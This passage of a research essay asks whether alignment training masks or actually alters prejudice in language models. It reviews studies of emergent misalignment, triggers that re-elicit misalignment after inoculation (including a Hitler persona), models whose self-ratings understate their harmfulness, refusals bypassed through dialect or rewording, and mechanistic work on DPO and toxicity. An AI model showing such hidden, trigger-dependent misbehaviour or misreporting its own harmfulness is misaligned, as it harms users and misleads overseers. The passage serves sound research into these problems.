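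It is also unclear whether the components correspond to anything inside a network. The equation describes only the probabilities of texts, which can be decomposed in more than one way. If a model gives a hostile answer 5 per cent of the time, we could describe it as having a component with weight 0.05 that is always hostile, or one with weight 0.10 that is hostile half the time. Longer texts rule out some decompositions, but Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components. In their experiments, they used a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for *P₋*.

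With this method, their estimate of β was about five times higher for the model trained on human feedback than for the one without that training. They conjecture that human feedback makes bad behaviour less probable but also more distinct, which would make it easier for a context to bring out. They studied only agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so the same may not hold for dialect prejudice.

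Even if the mixture assumption is true of a model, it doesn't settle whether training masked anything. If training lowered α and left *P₋* unchanged, we could equally well say that the ill-behaved component is intact but suppressed, or that the model is now less disposed to behave badly, since α helps determine its behaviour. To call the change a mask, we would need to find something that blocks the component.

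### Why outputs cannot identify a mask

A mask can lower the probability of a manifestation without reducing it to zero, as Turyn argues. Let *d* be the rate at which a model would respond negatively if nothing masked the disposition, and let *m* be the fraction of those responses that the mask blocks. The rate we observe is then

*r = d(1 − m)*

In the invented example, the rate for prompts that name Black people is 0.05 after training. This rate fits a disposition as strong as before with a mask that blocks seven-eighths of the responses (*d* = 0.40, *m* = 0.875), but it also fits a much weaker disposition with no mask (*d* = 0.05, *m* = 0). Any value of *d* from 0.05 to 1 fits if we choose *m* to match. Training could even have strengthened the disposition while adding a very effective mask.

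Repeating the test gives a more precise estimate of *r*, but doesn't separate *d* from *m*. Testing in other contexts doesn't necessarily help either, because each context may have its own *d* and *m*. Turyn argues that a fair coin that lands on heads doesn't have a masked disposition to land on tails, because it was only ever disposed to land on tails half the time. Likewise, a model that gives a hostile response 5 per cent of the time may have an unmasked disposition of strength 0.05.

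We could determine *m* by assuming that *d* is still 0.40, which gives *m* = 0.875. But this assumes that training left the disposition unchanged, which is what we would need to show to support the masking claim.

We could instead assume that dialect reveals the full strength of a single prejudice, with no mask. Then *d* is 0.70 after training and *m* is about 0.93 for racial labels. But the same assumption implies that *d* was 0.68 before training, when the rate for labels was 0.40, so a mask was already blocking about 41 per cent of the responses to labels. Under this assumption, training can't account for the whole mask. A simpler explanation is that the model always responded less strongly to labels than to dialect.

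We could determine *m* without such assumptions by using an intervention that removed only the mask. If the rate then rose from 0.05 to 0.40, *d* would be 0.40. If it stayed at 0.05, there was no mask of the kind the intervention removes. But it is hard to know that the intervention didn't also change *d* or add hostility of its own.

### Is a glass any different?

Someone might object that the same is true of glasses. Whether a glass breaks depends on the height, the floor and the temperature, and different people have different conditions in mind. Turyn gives the example, based on work by Fisher, of an interior designer who says that a television is disposed to break when dropped and a construction worker who says it isn't. Both can be right, because they are thinking of different surroundings. If a glass can still be fragile despite this, a model's dependence on context is no reason to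 deny that it has dispositions.

This is correct but incomplete. A model can be disposed to respond negatively to AAE in a specified range of contexts, just as a television can be disposed to break when dropped in an ordinary home. The idea of a mask is harder to apply to a model. With a packed glass, the blow and the packing are separate, so we can remove the packing and strike the glass in the same way. We also broadly agree on how people normally handle glasses, so we roughly know which conditions count as interference.

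A language model receives both the stimulus and whatever activates the supposed mask as tokens in one sequence. This alone doesn't prevent us from separating them. A person can swallow both a poison and its antidote, and we can still tell them apart by giving one without the other. Similarly, if a system prompt contains "do not comment on the way people speak", we can delete that sentence and keep the rest.

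It is hard to tell whether a disposition has been masked when the same words trigger both the disposition and the mask. Suppose the word "Black" activates a hostile association and also a learned mechanism that suppresses hostile answers. We can't delete the word to turn off the suppression without also deleting the stimulus. If we rephrase the prompt and hostility returns, we may have avoided the mask, or we may have supplied a different stimulus that always produced hostility in the model. For a glass, we might settle such a question by asking which of the two situations is normal, but prompts have no agreed normal condition.

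### Shallow dispositions instead of masks

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), Millière argues that training on human preferences reinforces "shallow behavioral dispositions", which are patterns of response to particular kinds of prompt and generalise only to similar prompts. A model that learns to refuse a simple request for bomb-making instructions will usually also refuse a similar request about missiles, but it may comply with a request for the same bomb-making instructions if it is worded in an unfamiliar way. When a prompt activates conflicting dispositions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, its wording determines which is stronger. Millière thinks current models cannot reliably stop and weigh the conflicting norms, as people can.

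His evidence includes DeepSeek R1, an early model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of his tests, R1 mentioned safety concerns in its reasoning and then produced harmful content anyway. This shows that written reasoning about a norm need not control the answer, though one model from early 2025 can't show that later models fail the same way.

For the invented model, the shallow account is simpler than masking because it doesn't require anything to block the hostile response. On this account, training gave the model a narrow disposition to respond fairly when a prompt names a race. It left the response to dialect almost unchanged, perhaps because the training data contained few examples in dialect. If there is a mask, removing it should bring back the hostile response to the same prompts that the model now answers fairly. If the shallow account is right, the model may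 continue to answer those prompts fairly, and hostility should become more common as prompts become less like the ones used in training.

Millière does accept part of the masking picture. He says preference training fails to remove unwanted *capacities* and only makes them harder to reach with ordinary prompts. A model could therefore keep a masked capacity to write racist text and also have a real but narrow disposition to treat named groups fairly.

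*The Personality Illusion* (2025) finds that the personality traits models report don't match their behaviour, and concludes that current alignment techniques "shape outputs rather than dispositions". But a model's self-description and its later behaviour are both outputs, in different contexts, and training that changes outputs in some contexts has changed what the model is disposed to do in them. The mismatch is good evidence that the change was narrow, but not that an older disposition remains underneath. *Functional Emotion Without Character* makes a more useful distinction between behaviour that satisfies evaluators on a set of tasks and internal processes that remain appropriate when contexts and incentives change.

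### When the distinction is well defined

The difference between a masked disposition and an altered one is the difference between two pairs of values for *d* and *m*. These values mean something only if there is a definite answer to how the model would respond with the mask removed and everything else the same. That requires four things:

1. We have said what has the disposition and which contexts matter, and given the contexts weights if the claim is about an overall rate.
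2. We can identify the supposed mask by something other than the fact that hostile answers are rare when it is present.
3. We can remove the mask without removing the stimulus or changing the causal base of the disposition.
4. "Without the mask" describes one particular context or network, or several that give nearly the same result.

An instruction in a system prompt can meet all four conditions. We can point to the instruction, delete it and run the same weights on the same question. The last condition can still be a problem, because deleting the instruction may give a different rate than replacing it with a neutral one of the same length. If the rates differ a lot, we have to say which comparison we mean.

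Whether a block in the weights meets the conditions depends on how training produced it. If training added a separate mechanism that cancels a hostile association, we can ask what the network would do without that mechanism. If training instead made small changes to many weights that also do other work, there may be no single answer to what the network would be like without the block. In that case, we can still say that the rate for racial labels fell from 0.40 to 0.05 and the rate for dialect rose from 0.68 to 0.70, but there would be no fact about whether the 0.05 comes from a weak prejudice or a strong, masked one.

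## Testing by changing the context

The easiest test for a masked disposition changes only the input, not the weights, so anyone who can send prompts to the model can run it. If training blocked a hostile response only in the contexts it covered, the response may return when a prompt has an unfamiliar format, a new topic or a different task. It is easy to get a misleading result, however, because the prompt itself can produce hostility in a model that had no hostile disposition.

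### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Choose contexts that might lift a mask without asking for the response. A tester could delete the system prompt, ask for the answer as a table, or ask for a ranking of applicants instead of a description. The stimulus, such as the word "Black", stays in the prompt.
2. Run the same prompts on the model from before the training and on the model from after it.
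3. Check whether the returned response matches the original one item by item, for instance adjective by adjective.
4. Run the same prompts on a model that lacks the bias.

Take the invented model whose hostile responses to prompts that name Black people fell from 40 to 5 per cent, and suppose a tester gets these rates:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | "Answer in a table" | "Answer as a bigot would" |
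|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 41% | 92% |
| After training | 5% | 38% | 88% |
| Never hostile | 2% | 3% | 85% |

Asking for a table brings the trained model's rate of hostile answers almost back to its old level and barely affects the model that was never hostile. This is good evidence that training left some of the hostile disposition in place. Asking for a bigot's answer makes all three models hostile, so we can't use it to learn what training did.

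Even the result for tables has two explanations. Training may have added a block that fails when the answer is a table, or it may have given the model a disposition to respond fairly only in prose, which Millière would call a shallow disposition. Changing the context can show that training did not remove a response everywhere, but it often can't distinguish a mask from a narrow alteration. Failing to find the response is even weaker evidence, because the tester may not have tried the right context.

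### Prompts that supply the response

A prompt that asks for prejudice is a mimic. It produces prejudiced output even in models that lack the disposition, just as the Hater of Styrofoam breaks a dish that isn't fragile. Most language models can write in the voice of a bigot, so a tester who asks for prejudiced text will nearly always get it.

The fourth step matters because a prompt's wording doesn't reliably show whether it works as a mimic. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used such controls to study a fault whose origin they knew. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples in which users ask for insecure code for legitimate purposes, such as teaching. The model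 then answered ordinary questions normally, but when a prompt said that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no such answers to the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain them. In GPT-4o, the rate was much lower, at 0.3 per cent.

Another of their experiments is a closer test of the claim that training masks a prejudice, because the corrective training came after the bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When they used a system prompt to request answers formatted as Python strings, which resemble the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41 per cent. Models trained on a mixture containing 90 per cent insecure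 code gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time under the same prompt.

The corrective training therefore did not remove the behaviour completely, although ordinary questions would have suggested it had. But it seems to have greatly weakened the behaviour, even in the context most likely to bring it out. This looks more like a disposition that has been largely changed than one left intact and masked. A tester should report how much of the response returns, not just that some of it does.

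Controls are harder to find for dialect prejudice. Dubiński and colleagues could compare their model with the version from before the bad fine-tuning, but a model that learned a prejudice in pretraining has no earlier, unbiased version. One substitute is to keep the context and change the group. If an unusual prompt makes a model equally hostile to white people, or to speakers of a dialect with no comparable stereotype, the hostility probably comes from the prompt.

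### Matching the response item by item

The average favourability of a model's associations can return to its old level even when the associations themselves have changed. Suppose that before training a model associated Black people mainly with "lazy" and "ignorant", and that after training, in the new context, it associates them with "loud" and "aggressive". The average favourability could be the same, but this would be poor evidence that the old associations had survived.

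With matched guise probing, a tester can correlate a model's adjective scores from before training with its scores in the new context afterwards. To interpret the result, the tester also needs to know how well the earlier model's scores correlate across two sets of texts, because a model as noisy as GPT-3.5 could produce a low correlation even if training had changed nothing.

A close match between the trained model's answers and those it gave before training can also be misleading, because a model prompted to play a bigot will draw on well-known stereotypes, which may be the same ones the earlier model had. The match therefore suggests masking only if the trained model resembles its earlier self more closely than an unbiased model does when given the same prompt.

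Differences between individual texts can also cancel out when averaged. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* therefore reports the average size of the difference between a model's ratings of two paired tweets, ignoring its direction. If a model rates half of the AAE tweets one point above their SAE versions and half one point below, the average difference is zero but the average size is one point. Random variation in the ratings also increases this measure, so a tester should measure how much repeated ratings of the same tweet differ before treating the figure as bias.

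### Recent tests with dialect

The same study, from May 2026, tests whether dialect bias depends on seeing two speakers together. It used the translated tweet pairs from the dialect study and had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model it calls GPT-4.0-mini rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets either one at a time or with both versions side by side.

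All three models favoured SAE when rating tweets in isolation, and favoured it more strongly when rating them side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised difference (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) was about 52 per cent larger side by side. Isolated ratings may mask some of the bias, but the side-by-side format could also inflate it, because putting two tweets together draws attention to whatever differs between them. A model might exaggerate a trivial difference in the same way. A control using two SAE tweets that differed only in, say, punctuation would help to distinguish these explanations.

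The researchers also tried telling the models which dialect each tweet was in. The labels increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini when tweets were presented side by side, but reduced it in DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA when tweets were presented alone. The researchers go too far in concluding that it is wrong to assume alignment training reduces overt dialect bias, because they did not test versions of these models from before that training, and naming a dialect is not the same as naming a race. The labelling results could mean that training masked the bias and the mask fails when a model has to compare texts, or that training only taught the models to treat texts fairly one at a time.

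The study's attempt to remove the bias is its most useful experiment for the masking question because it compares one model before and after training. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the scores that the original model had given to the tweet's SAE version, a method known as counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. When the model rated isolated tweets, as it had in training, the gap shrank for about half of the traits. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. For example, its introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements, but its results section lists both among the traits that got worse.

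In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight, though most of the changes were small. Because most gaps grew, the result suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model rates texts, and that the change carried over to comparisons unpredictably. If fine-tuning had only masked the bias and comparison had exposed it again, each gap should have returned to about its original side-by-side level. Instructing the model to rate fairly, which doesn't change its weights, sometimes reduced the bias more than fine-tuning did, but its effects varied more from run to run.

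In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who state an identity with users who only write in a dialect. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and collected over 24,000 responses. In one condition, the request began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In another, it contained no biography but was written in African American English or in Singlish, the English of Singapore. The sentence to complete stayed the same across conditions.

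Stating a Black identity made refusals more likely and the answers less similar to the original Wikipedia text. Asking in dialect brought the probability of refusal close to zero. Answers to dialect requests were also more similar to the original than answers to standard English requests, and less sanitised, particularly on politics and religion.

Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training works like a gate that opens or closes in response to explicit words. They ran both models locally, so any such gate would presumably be in the weights and not in a separate filter. If training masked an overt prejudice, a mechanism that reacts to "Black" and ignores dialect could be what blocks its expression. But here the mechanism blocks an answer to a question, and the experiment doesn't show that a hostile opinion of Black people lies behind the refusals. The negative content was about the topic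 of the sentence, not the user. Each dialect also had only one wording (the AAE request began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so the models may have responded to its informality. The result fits masking, a narrow alteration, or separate dispositions towards stated identity and dialect, and we can't tell which is right without the models from before safety training.

The housing study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), gives the most detail about particular adjectives. It tests ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each written in Standard American English (SAE), African American English (AAE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts present the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and each adjective's score is the change in its log-probability relative to the SAE version. For AAE, negative adjectives had an average score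 of only 0.032 for tenants, but 0.215 for neighbours and 0.198 for roommates. For Pidgin, the score was highest for tenants, at 0.181. A tester who used only one of these settings could badly misjudge the severity of either bias.

The adjectives differed too. As possible neighbours, AAE speakers were most strongly associated with "shady" and Pidgin speakers with "foreign". Across sentences and adjectives, the scores for the two varieties correlated at between 0.35 and 0.39. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both scores subtract the same SAE score. If the AAE, Pidgin and SAE scores were unrelated and had equal variance, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. So the study gives little reason to think that a single general hostility to Black speakers, or to non-standard English, explains both patterns. It favours separate dispositions towards the two dialects,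 though it doesn't test whether either is separate from the response to a racial label.

Part of the effect may not be prejudice. Replacing the dialects with trivial information, such as whether a person likes red or blue, produced scores not much smaller than the dialect scores. Some opposite adjectives also rose together: for Pidgin speakers as roommates, "loud" gained 0.349 and "quiet" gained 0.327. AAE and Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than SAE, which may disturb the models' probabilities generally. The study reports a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety is to predict and how negative its adjectives are, but this is calculated from four averages, one for each variety, and SAE's score is zero by definition.

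The study averages results across base models and models trained to follow instructions, so its averages don't show the effect of that training. Its claim that alignment leaves the associations in place is based on earlier work, including findings of bias from steering.

### Inoculation prompting

A response that returns in unusual contexts was not necessarily masked. The clearest counterexample is inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Inoculation Prompting* to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The developer adds an instruction asking for the trait to every training example and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

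In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. In another experiment, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code when asked to program.

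Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model. If the model already expects Spanish, training corrects its answers little and so puts less pressure on it to speak Spanish everywhere. As evidence, they tracked probabilities during training. With a neutral prompt, the probability of a Spanish answer in ordinary letters soon stopped rising, while the probability of an English answer in capitals kept rising toward 1.

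The trait is still easy to bring out after inoculation. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against five kinds of harmful data. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. This prompt is an instruction to act maliciously, so mimicry could account for part of the rise.

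Innocent prompts make a better test. Dubiński and colleagues found that "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers from an inoculated GPT-4.1, but not from the original model or from one fine-tuned on secure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar control for models inoculated with an invented word. Before the models were fine-tuned on risky advice, the ordinary prompt and three prompts containing cues all gave the same low rates of misalignment, 0.00 on one set of questions and 0.02 on another. Afterward, every cue raised the rate.

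It is simpler to say that these models acquired a disposition with a narrower stimulus, the instruction, than to say that they have a malicious disposition that the ordinary context masks. In these experiments, the model did not have the trait beforehand. It learned the trait from examples that always contained the instruction, and nothing in the method adds a block that would keep the trait from showing in other contexts. Leaving out the instruction doesn't mask the model's disposition to respond to it, just as warmth doesn't mask the disposition of Kittle's metal rod to break in extreme cold.

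An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, in which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models learned to answer as Hitler, supports this reading. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers to prompts in a certain format. Models inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" hardly ever did so without a system prompt, but almost always did with the instruction restored. If the instruction had only unmasked the disposition that ordinary training produces, we would expect a rate nearer 31 per cent. The inoculated training apparently created a stronger link between the instruction and the persona.

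Even when a disposition doesn't appear in response to every question, prompts that differ in meaning from the instruction can still bring it out. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought out the Hitler persona, and Tan and colleagues found that "You write *secure* code" produced some misalignment in models inoculated during insecure-code training. Results also varied between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90 per cent of the time, so a test on one trained model may not tell us much about the training method.

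To find what the effective prompts have in common, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations just before it answered with its activations on the inoculated training examples. For misalignment in the 7B model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt brought the trait back, compared with 0.67 for similarity in meaning between the prompts. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. The researchers selected the layer where the internal measure worked best, which may overstate its correlations, and a correlation doesn't show that the internal state causes the response. Still, the stimulus in these models may be better described as an internal state that several different prompts produce than as particular wording.

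None of this shows that training on human feedback works the same way. Inoculation limits a new trait as the model learns it, whereas the masking claim concerns a prejudice the model already had and that training reduced. But either process could leave a model behaving well by default and badly after certain cues. Someone who sees only that pattern can't tell whether a block has failed or the model learned to respond badly to those cues.

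### Asking the model about itself

A tester can also ask a model whether it is harmful or prejudiced. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) checked such answers against behaviour. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then realigned them with correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured harmfulness using the worst of ten responses to each of 320 provocative prompts, and asked the models to rate themselves in several ways, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful". The models saw no examples of their own behaviour.

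Across fifteen models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The ratings therefore carry information, at least about changes as large as these. But they recovered further than the behaviour did. For the trivia models, on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

| Measure | After misalignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

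The largest model came close to its original behaviour, with a harmfulness score of 0.18, so the gap was mainly in the two smaller models. Their self-ratings made realignment look much more effective than it was.

Training that makes a model describe itself as harmless may change that description more than it changes anything else. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their models could have learned the self-descriptions without any introspection, and warn that a model capable of deception might misreport. If a model rates itself as highly harmful, a tester has a reason to look further. An admission that something unusual triggers a behaviour could also be a reason. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with a hidden trigger agreed that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on a feature of the user's message. But a tester can't determine from a low harmfulness rating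 whether a disposition is gone or masked.

Self-reports are especially weak evidence about dialect prejudice. A question such as "Are you prejudiced against Black people?" names the group, so it is an overt prompt, and GPT-3.5 did well on those.

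## Testing by looking at and changing internal activity

If the same word triggers both a disposition and its mask, changing the prompt can't separate them. A tester then has to find the mechanism for each inside the network and disable one without the other. Anyone with the model's weights can try this by recording the activations while the model processes a prompt, changing them partway through, and seeing what happens to the output.

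Some claims about the inside of a model rest only on its outputs. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* locates the surviving associations in "internal probability distributions", but these are the model's next-word probabilities, which are outputs. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) infers from models' answers that alignment leaves stereotypical associations intact on tasks that don't look like bias tests. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave strongly counter-stereotyped answers to one type of question. Results that vary this much between tasks show that context affects a model's answers, but they don't show what is inside the network.

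### Finding an association and what opposes it

In most language models, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, and the final score of each word depends on the total. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each part of the network contributes to a word's score. Many of these parts are small units called neurons. Training gives neuron *i* two lists of numbers: *k_i*, which determines when the neuron becomes active, and *v_i*, which the neuron adds to the running list in proportion to its activity. If *x* is the running list when it reaches the neuron, and *e_w* is the list that the model uses to score word *w*, then

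*activity: m_i = σ(k_i · x)*

*direct contribution to the score of w: m_i × (e_w · v_i)*

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the function σ keeps the activity close to zero for most negative inputs. A neuron whose *v_i* promotes insults makes them more probable when it is active and has almost no effect otherwise.

Before training, the network scored a hostile word 2 points higher after "Black" than after "white". After training, it scored the word equally after both. If the neurons behind the old gap still add 2 points to it and others now subtract 2, the network contains an association and something that opposes it. If the old neurons contribute nothing, training may have changed their *v_i*, which would dismantle the association, or it may have changed earlier layers so that "Black" no longer activates these neurons. Researchers can check these possibilities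 separately.

A full test for a mask would have five steps:

1. In the model from before training, find the components that favour hostile words after "Black", and check that disabling them reduces hostility.
2. In the trained model, check that these components still exist and that "Black" still activates them.
3. Find the components that now oppose them, and check that they do little else.
4. Disable the opposing components. The hostile response should return, with the same adjectives as before.
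5. Disable both sets of components. The response should not return.

The last step matters because disabling the opposing components could create hostility that doesn't come from the old association.

### Three grades of evidence

The weakest internal evidence is that researchers can read some information from a model's activations. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether a text is racist. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, or may use it only to recognise a stereotype and not to apply one. A probe can also pick up the wrong property. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cites an argument by Herrmann and Levinstein that a probe trained only for accuracy can't distinguish truth from something that happens to coincide with truth in its examples.

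The second grade is that changing the activity changes the behaviour. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) claims to be the first use of steering to reduce bias against AAE. The bias here is a tendency to continue AAE texts in SAE, not a stereotype about speakers. The researchers subtracted the activations for SAE texts from those for matching AAE texts, averaged the differences over 7,000 pairs, and added the result to selected layers while the model ran. In all six instruction-trained models tested, this made the model more likely to continue AAE texts in AAE, with about twice the improvement of the best alternative method.

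That is useful for people who want a model to keep their dialect. But it doesn't show that training had suppressed an earlier willingness to write AAE, because adding whatever distinguishes AAE from SAE would probably push almost any capable model towards AAE.

The third grade is that the same mechanism produced the behaviour before training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) shows why this matters, using cases in which a model changes its answer because of an irrelevant cue, such as a suggested answer in the prompt. It reports that a direction in the activations of aligned models controlled this behaviour. Someone who looked only at those models might have concluded that the bias came from pretraining and survived alignment.

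Four of the five base models (the versions from before alignment) changed their answers only 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as their aligned versions did. The direction was faintly present in the base models, but alignment made it three to five times stronger and made it control the answers. The fifth base model, from the Qwen family, was an exception.

Only evidence of the third grade supports a claim of masking, because masking means that the causal base of an *earlier* disposition is still there. Evidence of the first two grades fits equally well with a mechanism that training created. Besides third-grade evidence, a masking claim needs evidence that the stimulus still reaches the mechanism and that something blocks the result.

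### Toxicity before and after training

The best-known attempt to follow a mechanism through training used GPT-2 medium, a small early model, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxicity, meaning abusive and obscene text, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons whose *v_i* pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made swear words and insults more likely.

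The researchers then tested whether such vectors contributed to toxic output. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, GPT-2's output had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic vector from the activations reduced the score to between 0.245 and 0.305, depending on the vector. Most studies lack this kind of causal evidence from before the corrective training.

Next they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts and needs no separate reward model. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. The toxic neurons kept almost exactly the same vectors but were less active. Lee and colleagues found that many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset, which shifted the running list of numbers away from the values that activate the toxic neurons. They concluded that training had bypassed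 the model's toxic capabilities rather than removed them.

We could call the offset a mask, because the toxic neurons remain and the offset keeps them from becoming active. We could also say that training altered the network by cutting the link between the prompts and the neurons. The shift was similar for many different prompts, which is some reason to treat the offset as a separate thing, though it need not be one, since new activations always equal the old ones plus some difference.

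Lee and colleagues also reversed the effect of training by making some toxic neurons easier to activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, almost exactly its original level of 0.453. This confirms that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but it doesn't show what would happen without the offset, because the intervention strengthened the neurons and left the offset in place. Making the same change to the original GPT-2 would have helped. If toxicity had risen well above 0.453 there, the intervention would have been adding toxicity as well as restoring it.

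Later work confirmed that the weights barely change but revised the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee (2024), studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They took each model from before DPO and set the activity of its toxic neurons to the levels found after DPO. This reproduced about 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5 per cent in the other models, which suggests that quieter toxic neurons were not the main reason for the reduction.

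The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Just over half of the neurons shifted in ways that reduced toxicity, while the others increased it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before training.

We can regroup these neurons to estimate how much of the change looks like masking. Two of the groups pushed the model towards toxicity before training and pushed less afterwards. The other two pushed against toxicity and generally pushed harder afterwards, and only this second change resembles masking. The percentages below, calculated from the published toxicity scores, show how much of DPO's effect the researchers reproduced by copying the shifts into the pre-DPO model.

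| Model | Weaker pushes towards toxicity | Those plus stronger pushes against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 117% |

Some figures exceed 100 per cent because the copying left out the neurons whose shifts increased toxicity. The split is rough, since neurons affect one another and the result could have differed if the researchers had copied the groups in another order. An offset in an earlier layer may also cause a weaker push.

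Even so, the same training method seems to have worked differently in different models. In GPT-2, weakening the pushes towards toxicity accounted for almost all of the improvement, whereas Llama needed much more opposition to those pushes. On the view that dispositions are contributions, Llama is the better candidate for a masked disposition. But the researchers didn't find a compact mechanism that they could remove to see what lay behind it in any of the models.

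### A changed representation of race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, studied racial bias before and after alignment and found evidence that alignment had changed how the model represents race. Valentin Hofmann, first author of the dialect study, was a co-author. The team wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to choose which of these kinds of words to pair with "black" and which with "white". An unbiased model should agree with none of the explicit statements and pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

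In Llama 3 70B, alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent but raised implicit bias from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. If alignment had only added a mask, and the implicit prompts had bypassed it, we would expect implicit bias to stay near 64.1 per cent. The higher rate suggests that alignment changed something else. It could have strengthened the association or made the model better at following the instructions. A base model that often answers arbitrarily will score closer to 50 per cent on both kinds of prompt, even if its associations are strong.

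Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model is less likely to interpret an ambiguous "black" as a race, so the prompt does not trigger what the model learned about avoiding racial bias. Consistent with this, implicit bias was 93.6 per cent when the prompt indicated that the words were colours, but 38.5 per cent when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white".

To look for the change inside the network, the researchers used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in an implicit prompt and inserted them into a different prompt, which asked whether an unspecified word referred to race or colour. They then calculated

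*race-blindness = change in P("colour") − change in P("race")*

where each change is relative to the same question without the inserted activations. The score was 0.188 for the aligned model and −0.022 for the base model, so alignment had made the model more inclined to treat the words as colours. With names, the aligned model scored −0.345, which shows that it could still represent race when the prompt was clear.

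The researchers next tried to make the aligned 8B model represent race. When they replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as races reduced the bias to about 42 per cent. Both interventions worked better in early layers than in late ones.

This explanation competes with masking because alignment changed the representation that the stimulus activates. It may still involve a block, since the proposal assumes that some safeguard responds to race, but Sun and colleagues did not locate one. The aligned model's pairings may also have more to do with the colour black than with Black people. The researchers count an association as biased whenever somebody could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging harm,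 but it doesn't show which disposition produced the association.

There are two other reasons for caution. The aligned 8B model was still explicitly biased in 61.1 per cent of cases, so the researchers looked for the mechanism in a model that did not clearly show the gap they wanted to explain. Replacing activations could also reduce implicit bias just by disrupting the model, because a model that paired at random would score 50 per cent. The weak effect in late layers is some evidence against this explanation, but the main text reports no comparison with random or irrelevant activations in the early layers.

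A similar change could help explain dialect prejudice. If alignment makes a model less likely to connect African American English with race, whatever it learned about treating racial groups fairly may not apply to speakers of the dialect. Researchers could test this by repeating the race-blindness measurement with texts in the dialect, in models from before and after alignment.

### Preferences behind refusals

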